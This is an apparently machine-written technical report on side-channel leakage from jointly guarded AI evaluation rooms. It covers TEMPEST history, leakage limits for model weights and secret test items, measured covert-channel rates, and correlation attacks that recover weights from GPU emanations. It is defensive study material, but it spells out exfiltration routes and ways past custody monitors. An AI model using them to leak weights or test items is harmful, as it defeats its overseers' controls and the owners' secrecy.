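# Electromagnetic, power-line and acoustic leakage from jointly guarded AI evaluation hardware

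## Joint custody and the signals it does not stop

An AI evaluation tests what a trained model can do and how it behaves. When one party owns the model and a rival owns the test, neither wants to hand its property over. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model. A developer who sees the test questions can train the model to answer them, which spoils the test. One solution is joint custody, in which both parties guard the hardware on which the model is tested and neither can access it alone.

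Suppose one government, the weight owner, lets another, the test owner, examine its most capable model. The test owner brings 1,000 test items, which are confidential questions and tasks with reference answers. Both sides load their secrets onto one rack of servers in a closed room. The servers run the model on every item, grade its replies and release a score in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. Guards from both governments stand at the door from the first loading until they have destroyed the drives.

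The host, which supplies the building, electricity and cooling, can be the weight owner, the test owner or a neutral third party. Hosting by the weight owner puts the test items at risk, while hosting by the test owner puts the weights at risk. With a third-party host, both are at risk, because the host may be less neutral than it appears or one side's intelligence service may be operating on its premises.

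Guards stop people from bringing in tools or taking out drives. Seals show whether anyone has opened a panel or swapped a board, and cameras record who touched what. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for checking compliance with AI treaties, suggests tamper-evident server enclosures and video cameras. If the room also has no network cable, the agreed score is the only information meant to leave it.

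Hardware under joint custody still gives off energy. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003), a Cambridge study of eavesdropping on computer displays, lists the forms this energy takes: electrical currents, heat, light, electromagnetic waves, sound and vibration. Most of it is heat or intended signal, but some of the rest varies with the data being processed. Emanation is the general word for energy that equipment gives off unintentionally while working. TEMPEST, originally a US code word, is the US and NATO name for the study and control of emanations that reveal what the equipment is processing.

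These emanations escape through the air, along wires and pipes, and through the building's structure. *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, by the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that they can travel half a mile or more through open space in some cases, and perhaps a mile or more along conductors such as power lines and water pipes. A pipe can carry the signal without being connected to the machine's circuits, because the emission induces a current in it. Those distances come from mid-twentieth-century cipher machines and teletypes, so they show which routes to check in an AI server room but are a poor guide to how far its signals would travel.

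### Why a working chip gives off signals

The transistors in a digital chip act as switches. When a switch changes state, it charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, which takes a pulse of current. The size of the combined pulse depends on how many switches change at once, and that depends on the data. For example, changing a four-bit register from 0000 to 1111 flips four bits, while changing it from 0000 to 0001 flips one. So when the rack multiplies a secret weight by a number derived from a secret test item, the current varies slightly with both.

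That varying current creates electric and magnetic fields, part of which radiate as radio waves. It also makes the current in the building's power feed rise and fall with the hardware's workload. Coils and capacitors flex under the changing forces, sending vibrations into the air and the floor.

Van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) explains why fast switching makes the radio leakage worse. A square-edged signal contains components at many multiples of its basic frequency. These components weaken as the frequency rises, but the circuits become better antennas, and the two effects can roughly cancel up to several hundred megahertz. Nearby wires that were not meant to carry the signal, such as the equipment's own power cable in van Eck's example, can also pick it up and radiate it.

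How much a cable radiates depends heavily on the path the current takes back. Normally current goes out on one wire and returns on the other (differential mode), and the two fields nearly cancel. Some current may instead flow the same way on both wires and return through the ground or a stray capacitance (common mode), and then the fields add up. For a cable much shorter than the wavelength, Kuhn gives these worst-case estimates of the electric field, in volts per metre:

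Differential mode: E = 1.316 × 10⁻¹⁴ · f² · l · d · I / D

Common mode: E = 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ · f · l · I / D

Here f is the frequency in hertz, l the cable's length, d the gap between the wires and D the distance to the listener, all in metres, and I the current in amperes. For a one-metre cable with wires 2 mm apart, carrying a milliampere at 30 MHz, the field ten metres away is about 2.4 microvolts per metre from differential-mode current and about 3.8 millivolts per metre from common-mode current, some 1,600 times as much. Common-mode current is also harder to predict because it depends on stray capacitances, so drawings of the rack are not enough to determine how much it radiates. Kuhn notes that engineers usually have to measure the current by clamping a probe round the cable.

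In the far field, an antenna receives radiated waves, whose electric and magnetic parts stand in a fixed ratio. The near field is the region close to the source, typically within a wavelength, where that ratio can be quite different. A small probe in the near field, almost touching a chip, can follow the activity of one part of it. The wavelength is about 30 cm at 1 GHz and 3 km at 100 kHz, so the host's whole building may lie in the near field of slow variations in supply current, and a coil in the wall may pick them up better than an antenna. But near fields weaken steeply with distance and joint custody keeps probes off the chip, so an experiment that needs such a probe is weak evidence about what a recorder behind a wall could pick up.

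Engineers express such losses in decibels (dB), a logarithmic ratio. Every 10 dB of attenuation divides the signal's power by ten. Field strength and voltage are proportional to the square root of power, so it takes 20 dB to divide them by ten. A wall's shielding effectiveness is its attenuation in decibels at a given frequency. A wall with 60 dB of shielding lets through a millionth of the power and a thousandth of the field strength.

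An eavesdropper can offset some of the shielding by averaging many traces of the same computation. A trace is one recording of an emanation during one run, and it may be mostly noise. Averaging reduces the noise and leaves the signal. If the noise is independent from run to run and the traces line up, averaging 100 traces improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB and averaging 10,000 improves it by 40 dB, which in principle cancels 40 dB of shielding. Averaging exposes the weights more than the test items, because the same weights pass through the chips repeatedly as the model works through 1,000 items, whereas the parties can agree to run each item only once.

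Correlation analysis and profiling go beyond averaging. In correlation analysis, the eavesdropper predicts the emanation for each candidate value of a secret number and keeps the value whose prediction best fits many traces. In profiling, he first trains a recogniser on traces from a copy of the target system whose data he knows, then applies it to the real target. A host that can buy the same model of server can take as long as it needs for this training.

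The leakage described so far is passive, meaning that the emanations carry information nobody arranged to send. In deliberate signalling, tampered hardware or software uses emanations to send data out. Kuhn also distinguishes a system's normal operation from software written to modulate data into emitted energy, and some of his own experiments made a display's emissions easier to receive. In the example, a hidden routine in the weight owner's software could make the processors work hard for a moment to send a 1 and idle to send a 0, while a meter on the building's power feed recorded the test items bit by bit. The sender can pick the frequency that escapes best and repeat any lost data. A room that is adequate against passive leakage may therefore fail against deliberate signalling.

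### From a wartime teletype to van Eck's television

Armies exploited stray signals before there were computers. Kuhn recounts that German troops in the First World War listened to enemy field telephones by picking up the return current through the earth. TEMPEST itself dates to 1943 and began with the 131-B2, a Bell Telephone mixing device that the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teletype messages. According to the NSA, a researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike every time the machine stepped. He examined the spikes more closely and found he could read the plain text from them.

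The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered in the field, so Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the road from a working Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plain text.

Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its lines and masking its signals with others. Its modified mixer was almost completely enclosed, which trapped heat and made maintenance harder, and the Signal Corps turned it down. Commanders instead got a warning and advice to control a zone about 100 feet across. The problem was then forgotten until 1951, when the CIA reported reading plain text from the same type of mixer a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Under a new rule, stations had to control 200 feet of ground in every direction, run at least ten teletypes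 at once, or get a waiver. According to the NSA article, the 200 feet were arbitrary, chosen as the most that most stations could reasonably maintain.

Later fixes tended to leave some leakage. Engineers altered teletypes so that all the relays fired together, producing one spike per character instead of five, but the spike's height still varied by character, and analysts could still read it quickly. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of rotors moving.

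The NSA article describes two discoveries that are especially relevant to assessing a host. In 1962 an officer in Japan spotted a concealed antenna under the eaves of a government-controlled hospital, about 100 feet from his cipher centre. It was gone the next day. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, and also a large metal grid buried in the cement of the ceiling over the communications area, with a wire leading off somewhere. The article does not establish what the antenna or the grid collected, but the discoveries show that the places to look include the building's structure and neighbouring buildings, which guards at a rack cannot see.

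Van Eck brought the subject to the public. While working for the Dutch telephone authority, he used an ordinary television set to read computer screens from about 50 metres away, or about 10 metres away when the screen had a metal housing. Field strength in open space is inversely proportional to distance, so that fivefold difference corresponds to roughly 14 dB of shielding from the housing. None of the screens he tested exceeded the interference limits proposed at the time, so a machine can evidently meet rules against disturbing radio reception and still leak its contents.

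People often cite his range of one kilometre, but it was an estimate. He added 10 dB for a directional antenna and about 3 dB for favourable reflections, which together would extend a 50-metre range to a little over 200 metres. The rest of the kilometre depends on his observation that the screens radiated most strongly between the television bands, where his receiver could not tune. A screen is also an easy target because it redraws the same picture many times a second, which gives an eavesdropper repeated traces.

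### What exists today

Much of the official knowledge is still secret. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a US Congressional Research Service memo to Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) found no uniform federal policy against such leakage and no public technical specifications for controlling it. The policy they did find seemed to concern cipher equipment more than general-purpose computers. Wyden's office (2026) published the memo with a letter of 4 March, in which he and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. The GAO's last review dates from 1986 and did not assess whether the countermeasures worked.

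The memo is useful on policy but less precise on physics. It says antennas can pick up emanations from as far as a mile away, while the NSA article gives that distance only for conductors. It also says that many machines running together in a cloud data centre mask one another's emanations, which it counts as a side benefit. Van Eck's experiments suggest otherwise, because even two screens of the same type resonated at different frequencies, so an eavesdropper could pick one out of a cluster. Neither source reports tests on AI servers, and a party preparing a room should not count on masking until someone has measured it there.

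Jaikaran and Benson observe that the equipment for detecting emanations is easy to get, but the skill needed for a real attack is poorly understood. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, a 2006 paper, likewise identified few published cases in which an attacker had gained anything practical. The memo attributes this partly to ordinary hacking, which works so well that spies seldom need subtler methods. Joint custody is meant to prevent ordinary hacking. If it succeeds, an eavesdropper will have fewer easy alternatives, so the rarity of past TEMPEST attacks is poor reassurance.

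No evaluation under joint custody between rival states appears in public sources up to late November 2026, though one may have taken place unreported. Current knowledge of such evaluations comes from proposals and laboratory work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running evaluations in a "mutually trusted data center", where both parties think a leak very unlikely, and warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced adversaries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) envisages data centres with no network connection that release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance, but these would still have power feeds and cooling systems that could leak information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues,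 2026) comes closest to addressing this problem. It specifies a gateway that would remove analogue and timing side channels from a data centre's communication lines, but its stated aim covers only the wires the gateway taps.

The closest thing to a working precedent is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the pilot relied on security features inside the chips, and the participants were not rival states.

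Washington and Beijing are discussing AI, but not joint custody of evaluation hardware. After their summit in September 2026, the two governments planned a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The experts consulted for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect technological cooperation to be on the agenda. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They could exchange practices without exposing a model or a test. The later agreement that Bessent described on 20 November concerned human control of military decisions, and The Straits Times' report on it, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions no joint testing.

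## Setting a leakage limit for each secret

No practical room stops every emanation, so each owner has to set a leakage limit for each of its secrets. The limit is the maximum number of bits about the secret that the owner will accept leaking during the whole evaluation. An engineer can use it to work out how much shielding the room needs, and an inspector can use it to judge whether the room has enough.

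Security researchers have proposed a similar limit for data centres, a cap on the total data that leave over the network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave the building, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. But a network cap doesn't count radio waves or changes in supply current, so a jointly guarded room needs a separate limit for emanations.

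### How big the secrets are

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 560 gigabits, but a thief who compresses it first might need to extract less. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that weights can shrink 16 to 100 times with little loss if the thief is willing to retrain the model afterwards. They appear to count from 16 bits a weight, in which case an 8-bit model would shrink only 8 to 50 times. Their firmest result is for a small model, whose accuracy on a standard test fell 1.6% at 1.15 bits a weight. At that density, the 70-billion-weight model would take up about 80 gigabits. They also suggest that 0.1 bits a weight, or 7 gigabits in total, may be possible for a model this large. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the restored model.

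The test is roughly 220,000 times smaller than the weights. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that each token takes at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. A test with 1,000 items of 150 tokens each therefore comes to about 2.6 megabits.

Text is also predictable, so it compresses well. *LLMZip* (2023) used a language model to compress English text to between 0.71 and 0.84 bits a character. At about four characters a token, that would compress the 1,000 items to 0.4 to 0.5 megabits. Rinberg and colleagues cite a compression ratio of about 0.1 for Wikipedia, which would mean 0.26 megabits here. That figure may be too low, because language models are trained on a lot of Wikipedia text and should not have been trained on a secret test.

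A sender can compress the test further if the exact wording doesn't matter. When Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as briefly as possible before compressing them, the compression ratio fell to between 0.034 and 0.039. Test items that shrank as much would take roughly 90 to 100 bits each, or about 0.1 megabits for the whole test. This is only a rough guide because the experiment used answers rather than questions, but a cautious test owner should plan for that much compression.

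The same paper reports ratios as low as 0.0006, which a test owner can ignore. In that experiment, a small model asked a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, then revised its own answer. Both models already had the problem, so the ten bits carried hints about the answer but none of the problem itself. On the easier tests, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions.

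An eavesdropper who knows where an item came from may still need very few bits to identify it. If the test owner drew its 1,000 items from a public pool of a million, identifying all 1,000 takes only about 11,400 bits, however long the items are.

A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. It is usually larger than the test and smaller than the full set of weights. If the original model is public, the adapter may be all the weight owner has to hide. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the smallest ordinary adapter for an 8-billion-weight model at about 3 million numbers, which is 48 megabits at 16 bits each.

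They then trained much smaller adapters. One with 13 numbers, 208 bits in all, raised a model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. A thief couldn't necessarily compress an ordinary adapter to 208 bits, because the researchers trained theirs at that size from the start, for maths only, and by rewarding correct answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance. Still, a weight owner should check the size of its own adapter before assuming that the adapter is too large to leak.

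The smallest secret is the pass or fail verdict, a single bit that the parties may want to keep to themselves until both governments approve its release.

### How much an owner can afford to lose

Size alone doesn't settle the limit, because losing a thousandth of a secret may be harmless or disastrous. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020), in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, measure leakage by how much it helps someone guess. They divide the eavesdropper's chance of guessing right with the recording by his chance without it, and take the logarithm. In base 2, a leak of one bit doubles his chance and a leak of ten bits multiplies it by about 1,000. Maximal leakage is the worst case over everything he might be trying to guess:

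L = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

Here x is the activity in the hardware that depends on the secret, y is what the eavesdropper records, and p(y|x) is the probability of recording y when the activity is x. For each possible recording y, the owner finds the highest p(y|x) across all activities x, then adds up these maximums. The owner doesn't need to know which secret the eavesdropper is after, or how likely each of its values was beforehand. Independent noise in the eavesdropper's receiver can only lower the result, so leaving that noise out doesn't make the result too low.

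Because the measure covers anything an attacker might guess, a limit protects only pieces of the secret that are larger than the limit. A limit of 1,000 bits is a tiny fraction of a 2.6-megabit test, but 1,000 bits could hold ten whole items in rewritten form. Each owner should therefore start from the smallest piece whose leak would do harm.

For the weight owner, that piece is probably large. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. If so, the weight owner might accept losing 70 megabits, which is 1% of the smallest estimate above. An ordinary adapter needs a much lower limit.

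A leaked test item is useful even without the others. A test owner that can tolerate losing ten of its 1,000 items might set a limit of about 900 bits, and one that can't tolerate losing any needs a limit below 90. The limit also depends heavily on whether the owner will reuse the items. The sealed model can't learn from a leak during its own evaluation, so the main damage is to later tests. An owner that retires its items after one use can accept a higher limit, unless the items themselves contain something dangerous.

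Dividing the limit by the length of the evaluation gives the average rate at which the room is allowed to leak. The length should be measured from when the parties load the secrets until the guards destroy the drives. The limit covers total leakage through radio, magnetic fields, power lines and sound. The table applies this to a 24-hour evaluation. Its percentages are examples, and each owner would have to choose its own.

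| Secret | Size | Example limit | Average rate allowed over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 to 560 gigabits | 70 megabits | 810 bit/s |
| Ordinary adapter | 48 megabits | 480 kilobits (1%) | 5.6 bit/s |
| Test items, if ten may leak | 0.1 to 2.6 megabits | 900 bits | one bit every 96 seconds |
| Test items, if none may leak | 0.1 to 2.6 megabits | under 90 bits | one bit every 16 minutes |
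| Pass or fail verdict | 1 bit | well under 1 bit | practically none |

Even a leak of one bit per second would release 86,400 bits in 24 hours, enough to carry nearly the whole test in rewritten form.

### The most that a deliberate sender can achieve

Whether a room stays within its allowance depends on how strong the signal is when it reaches the eavesdropper. The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the ceiling:

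C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity, the most bits per second it can carry reliably. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal uses. S and N are the signal and noise power at the receiver within that range. S/N is a plain ratio, so a value in decibels needs converting first. If the ratio varies with frequency, engineers split the range into narrow bands and add up their capacities.

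The theorem's limit already allows for the best possible sender and receiver, so tampered hardware can't exceed it with cleverer coding. The hardware can raise the limit only by sending a stronger signal or using a wider range of frequencies. The host can also raise it by moving its receiver closer or buying one with less noise. A party assessing someone else's building should therefore assume the strongest signal the hardware could give off and the lowest noise a well-equipped listener could achieve. It also has to add together the capacities of all the separate routes out of the room.

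The formula implies that shielding achieves little if it only brings a strong signal down to the noise level, and that most of the benefit comes from shielding beyond that. For example, a channel 1 MHz wide with a signal 60 dB above the noise has a capacity of about 20 megabits a second. A wall with 60 dB of shielding makes the signal and noise equal, which reduces the capacity only 20 times, to one megabit a second. Another 60 dB reduces it almost 700,000 times, to 1.4 bits a second. Once the signal is well below the noise, capacity is roughly 1.44 × B × S/N, so every further 10 dB divides it by ten.

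Capacity suits deliberate signalling, where the sender and listener cooperate. It can understate the risk from passive leakage, because an eavesdropper may gain from a guess that is only slightly better than chance. Suppose a recording reveals the pass or fail verdict correctly 60% of the time. The channel's capacity is 0.03 bits per reading. But the eavesdropper's chance of being right has risen from 50% to 60%, which is a maximal leakage of 0.26 bits, nine times as much. Wu and colleagues found a significant gap between the two measures for leakage through the time a computer takes to decrypt messages with RSA, a common encryption scheme. The gap matters most for tiny secrets like the verdict, because the eavesdropper needs only one good guess.

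### What experiments have achieved

Published experiments show how much data ordinary computers can send without an added transmitter. The researchers controlled what the sending machine did in each experiment, so the results are evidence about deliberate signalling rather than passive leakage.

The fastest channel used radio. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes BitJabber, a 2020 experiment that reached 300 kilobits a second with the receiver right next to the machine and 100 kilobits a second through 15 cm of concrete. With a standard metal computer case, its range was about three metres.

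Power lines carried less data. *PowerHammer* (2018) reports sending 1,000 bits a second to a probe on the computer's own power cable, but only 10 bits a second to a probe in the electrical panel for the whole floor. The difference matters under joint custody because guards can watch the cable inside the room, while the panel may be somewhere only the host can go.

Magnetic fields carry data more slowly still, but at low frequencies they pass through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. *ODINI* (2018) reports a top rate of 40 bits a second and a range of 1 to 1.5 metres. *MAGNETO* (2018) reports 0.2 to 5 bits a second over at most 12 cm.

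The latest magnetic result comes from Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*. Their system, MagWhisper, sent 133 bits a second from desktop computers with consumer graphics cards, at a default distance of 10 cm. Between 1.2% and 3% of the bits arrived wrong, depending on the card. They slowed it to 72 bits a second for tests with a Faraday cage and through a 25 cm concrete wall. Adding error correction cut the useful rate to 41 bits a second and left fewer than one bit in a thousand wrong.

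In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues give MagWhisper a maximum magnetic range of 35 cm, and the paper reports a 5.5% error rate at that distance. The same activity also produces radio waves, which an antenna 14 metres away received at 133 bits a second, but the researchers note that shielding can block these waves.

*MagWhisper* also claims a rate 13 times that of earlier magnetic systems and a longer range. The comparison uses a figure of only 10 bits a second at 20 cm for *ODINI*. By the figures reported in *ODINI* itself, MagWhisper is about three times as fast as ODINI but has a shorter range.

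The next table converts these rates into transfer times, using 2.55 megabits for the test, 48 megabits for the adapter and 560 gigabits for the weights. The times exclude delays from errors, except where the rate already includes error correction. The 5 kbit/s rate comes from the MIRI survey's argument about tolerable leakage, not from an experiment.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Distance and barrier | Test items | Adapter | Weights |
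|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber (radio) | 300 kbit/s | Next to the machine | 9 seconds | 2 min 40 s | 22 days |
| BitJabber (radio) | 100 kbit/s | 15 cm of concrete | 26 seconds | 8 minutes | 65 days |
| MIRI | 5 kbit/s | None specified | 8.5 minutes | 2 h 40 min | 3.5 years |
| *PowerHammer* | 1 kbit/s | Computer's own power cable | 43 minutes | 13 hours | 18 years |
| MagWhisper (magnetic) | 133 bit/s | 10 cm | 5.3 hours | 4 days | 133 years |
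| MagWhisper (magnetic, with error correction) | 41 bit/s | Faraday cage, or 25 cm of concrete | 17 hours | 14 days | 430 years |
| *ODINI* (magnetic) | 40 bit/s | Up to 1 to 1.5 m, Faraday cage | 18 hours | 14 days | 440 years |
| *PowerHammer* | 10 bit/s | Electrical panel for the floor | 3 days | 56 days | 1,800 years |
| *MAGNETO* (magnetic) | At most 5 bit/s | Up to 12 cm | 6 days | 111 days | 3,500 years |

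Compression would shorten all of these transmission times. If the sender compressed the test to a tenth of its size, a channel running at 41 bits a second would carry it out of the Faraday cage in under two hours. Rewriting the items before compressing them would cut that to about 40 minutes. *SPECTER* (2026), which covers another low-rate channel, also concentrates on short, high-value secrets rather than bulk data.

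These rates may not apply to an AI server rack. *PowerHammer* tested a desktop PC, a server and a small low-power device, and MagWhisper ran on consumer graphics cards. A rack draws far more current, which could make its signals stronger, but the signals from its many processors might also interfere with one another. The receiver was also very close in most of the magnetic tests. A host would need a sensor in the floor or wall right beside the rack to repeat them.

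These rates are for a machine's standard parts, and someone who tampered with the hardware could exceed them by adding a transmitter. The MIRI survey notes that household adapters already send several megabits a second over power lines. At two megabits a second, the full 560 gigabits would leak in a little over three days. The parties can therefore rely on the weights' size for protection only if they have made sure that nobody has hidden a fast channel in the rack.

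### Whether a few kilobits a second is tolerable

The MIRI survey suggests that a data centre can tolerate leakage in the single-digit kilobits per second. It deals with a different problem from securing an evaluation room, so the same limit may not apply there, though the parties could save a lot of money if it did.

In the paper's scenario, a state has promised not to use its AI chips for certain purposes. The state owns the data centre, while the other side puts monitors on the communication cables and sends inspectors. The operator might secretly train a model, or run one it hasn't declared, and smuggle the data past the monitors. The paper assumes the operator is a "covert adversary", which will exploit any gap but avoids anything that carries a high risk of discovery, because getting caught once means defeat.

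A leak of a few kilobits a second would be useless for training that keeps many machines in step, and nearly useless for secretly running one model across several machines. Moving the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in or out at 5 kbit/s would take over three years. Tolerating this much leakage also makes the defences far cheaper. The author estimates that the parts for an example design of enclosures, filters and monitors would cost under 1% of the price of the hardware they guard. These conclusions come from a three-week research sprint, and the author expects the parties would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on such a design.

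The argument also applies reasonably well to the weights if the evaluation is short. In 24 hours, a leak of 5 kbit/s would release 432 megabits, which is less than 0.1% of the uncompressed weights and about 6% of the 7-gigabit estimate. This exceeds the 70-megabit limit in the example, but a weight owner confident that fragments are worthless might accept it. Over a month, the same leak would release 13 gigabits, which on the most pessimistic estimate is enough for the whole model. The argument fails for an ordinary adapter, which would leak completely in under three hours.

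It does not protect the test at all, because at 5 kbit/s all 1,000 items would leak in under nine minutes, even uncompressed. The survey's design also does not address magnetic leakage, on the grounds that its low frequency limits its rate. That is a serious omission for a test owner, because *ODINI* and MagWhisper both reached rates that could carry the test out of a Faraday cage within a day.

Fear of discovery doesn't help much either. Someone recording from the next room transmits nothing, so the monitors have no signal to detect. If the leakage is passive, nobody has tampered with the hardware, and inspectors could take every server apart without finding a fault. The survey contrasts an operator who must never be caught with the ordinary defender of a secret, who may lose it through one mistake. Discovery also comes too late. Inspectors can shut down a hidden training run when they find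 it, but they can't make a test item secret again after a rival has read it.

Deterrence has some effect on deliberate signalling, because somebody has to put the software or transmitter into the rack, where the other side may find it. Guards can also run their own receivers inside the room, but they cannot see the host's recorder.

The survey's method of calculation is still useful, but the leakage rate it tolerates is too high for a test owner that must not lose a single item. The survey calculates that holding a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s requires a signal about 62 dB below the noise. The test owner needs to hold the same band to 90 bits in 24 hours, which requires a signal 121 dB below the noise. The difference is nearly 60 dB, or a signal almost a million times weaker. A room built to the survey's standard may protect a large model's weights well enough during a one-day evaluation,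 but the test owner would have to get the remaining 60 dB some other way or accept that its items could leak.

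## Judging whether radio and magnetic leakage exposes the weights

A test owner that hosts the evaluation can record the chips' emissions and try to calculate the weights from them, even if nobody has tampered with the hardware or software. Researchers have recovered weights this way from small circuit boards, with a probe almost touching the electronics. From a metre away, they have narrowed down the values of a few individual weights, under assumptions that made the task easier. A model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, is much easier to recover, and one group did so from several metres away and through walls.

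### How correlation analysis finds a weight

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The chip keeps the running total in a register, a small store inside the processor, and overwrites it at each step. Each overwrite flips some of the register's bits, and each flip draws a little current. An eavesdropper can't see the bits, but can calculate how many would flip for any guessed weight.

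A weight stored as an 8-bit number between 0 and 255 has 256 candidate values. In this example, a register holds 100, and the chip adds the weight times an input. If the weight is 11 and the input is 3, the total goes from 100 (01100100 in binary) to 133 (10000101), and four bits flip. If the weight were 12, the total would go to 136 (10001000), and five bits would flip. The table compares an eavesdropper's recording of the emanation for five known inputs, in arbitrary units, with the predicted flips for three of the candidates.

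| Input | Recorded strength | Flips if weight is 11 | Flips if weight is 12 | Flips if weight is 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 5.8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Correlation with the recording | | 0.997 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The last row is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²]

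Here p is the predicted number of flips, t is the recorded strength, and p̄ and t̄ are their averages. The eavesdropper calculates ρ for all 256 candidates and sorts them. The true value's rank is its place in that list, where rank 0 is first.

The weight 12 fits badly, although it is next to the true value, 11. The weight 22 fits almost as well as 11 because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place to the left. Five readings can't reliably separate 256 candidates, so the eavesdropper adds traces until one candidate fits clearly better than the rest. If the register had started at zero, 11 and 22 would have flipped the same number of bits for every input, and more traces wouldn't have helped. The eavesdropper would then have had to include the next weight in the analysis too.

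A real chip adds noise, because it makes many calculations at once and the probe picks up all of them. Suppose n other calculations of similar size run alongside the target, on values the eavesdropper can't predict. The correlation ρ for the right candidate then falls to about 1/√n. The number of traces he needs grows roughly as 1/ρ², so it rises in proportion to n. A busy chip also doesn't always perform a given step at the same moment, so the eavesdropper has to line the traces up first.

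The method also requires the eavesdropper to know the input and the previous total, because without them he can't make a prediction to compare with the recording. In deeper layers the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, so he has to recover the layers in order and calculate the outputs of each. Mistakes in an early layer would spoil his predictions for later ones.

### Recovering weights with a probe at the chip

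The first attacks were on very simple chips. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered a small network's weights, its layers and the number of neurons in each layer. The network ran on microcontrollers, the small processors in household appliances, at clock speeds of 20 and 84 MHz. A microcontroller does little in parallel, so little other activity masks the signal from the bit flips. The experiment established the method but is weak evidence about AI servers.

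In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) extended it to graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI models run. They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the chips with a fan and held a small probe between capacitors near the processor. On one board, those capacitors belonged to the power-supply circuit. The table gives the preprint's results, all for an image-recognition network. A streaming multiprocessor is one of the blocks of parallel circuits that make up an Nvidia GPU.

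| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming multiprocessors | 1 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The eavesdropper needs to record only once, because he can test every weight against the same traces. The researchers estimated that recovering a whole network of this kind was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

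Before looking for any weight, they used a cheaper test to find out where and when the board leaked. On a copy of the target whose weights they controlled, they made one set of recordings with a particular weight fixed and another with that weight changing at random. Then they compared the two sets at each instant:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In this formula, m is the average signal in each set, s² its variance and n the number of traces. By convention, t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. The test can detect a leak with far fewer traces than an attack needs. On the Jetson Nano, 30,000 traces were enough to show that the first weight leaked, while recovering individual parameters took up to 20 million. A positive result therefore means that some information about the weight escapes, but an eavesdropper may be unable to use it.

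In the 8-bit experiment, the chip added four products in one instruction, so the new total usually depended on four weights, and the eavesdropper had to search about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The researchers avoided this larger search in the first layer by using images with a single colour channel. In a separate test on another type of layer, they set three of every four inputs to zero. They did not recover deeper 8-bit layers.

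Large language models run mainly on tensor cores, circuits inside a GPU that multiply blocks of numbers in one instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano running at 920 MHz. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network, again with a probe right at the chip.

*Kraken* needed fewer traces because it used the parallel calculations instead of treating them as noise. The tensor core multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at the same time. An eavesdropper who knows all 16 can predict the flips for each product and add them up:

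P = Σᵢ HD(old totalᵢ, new totalᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

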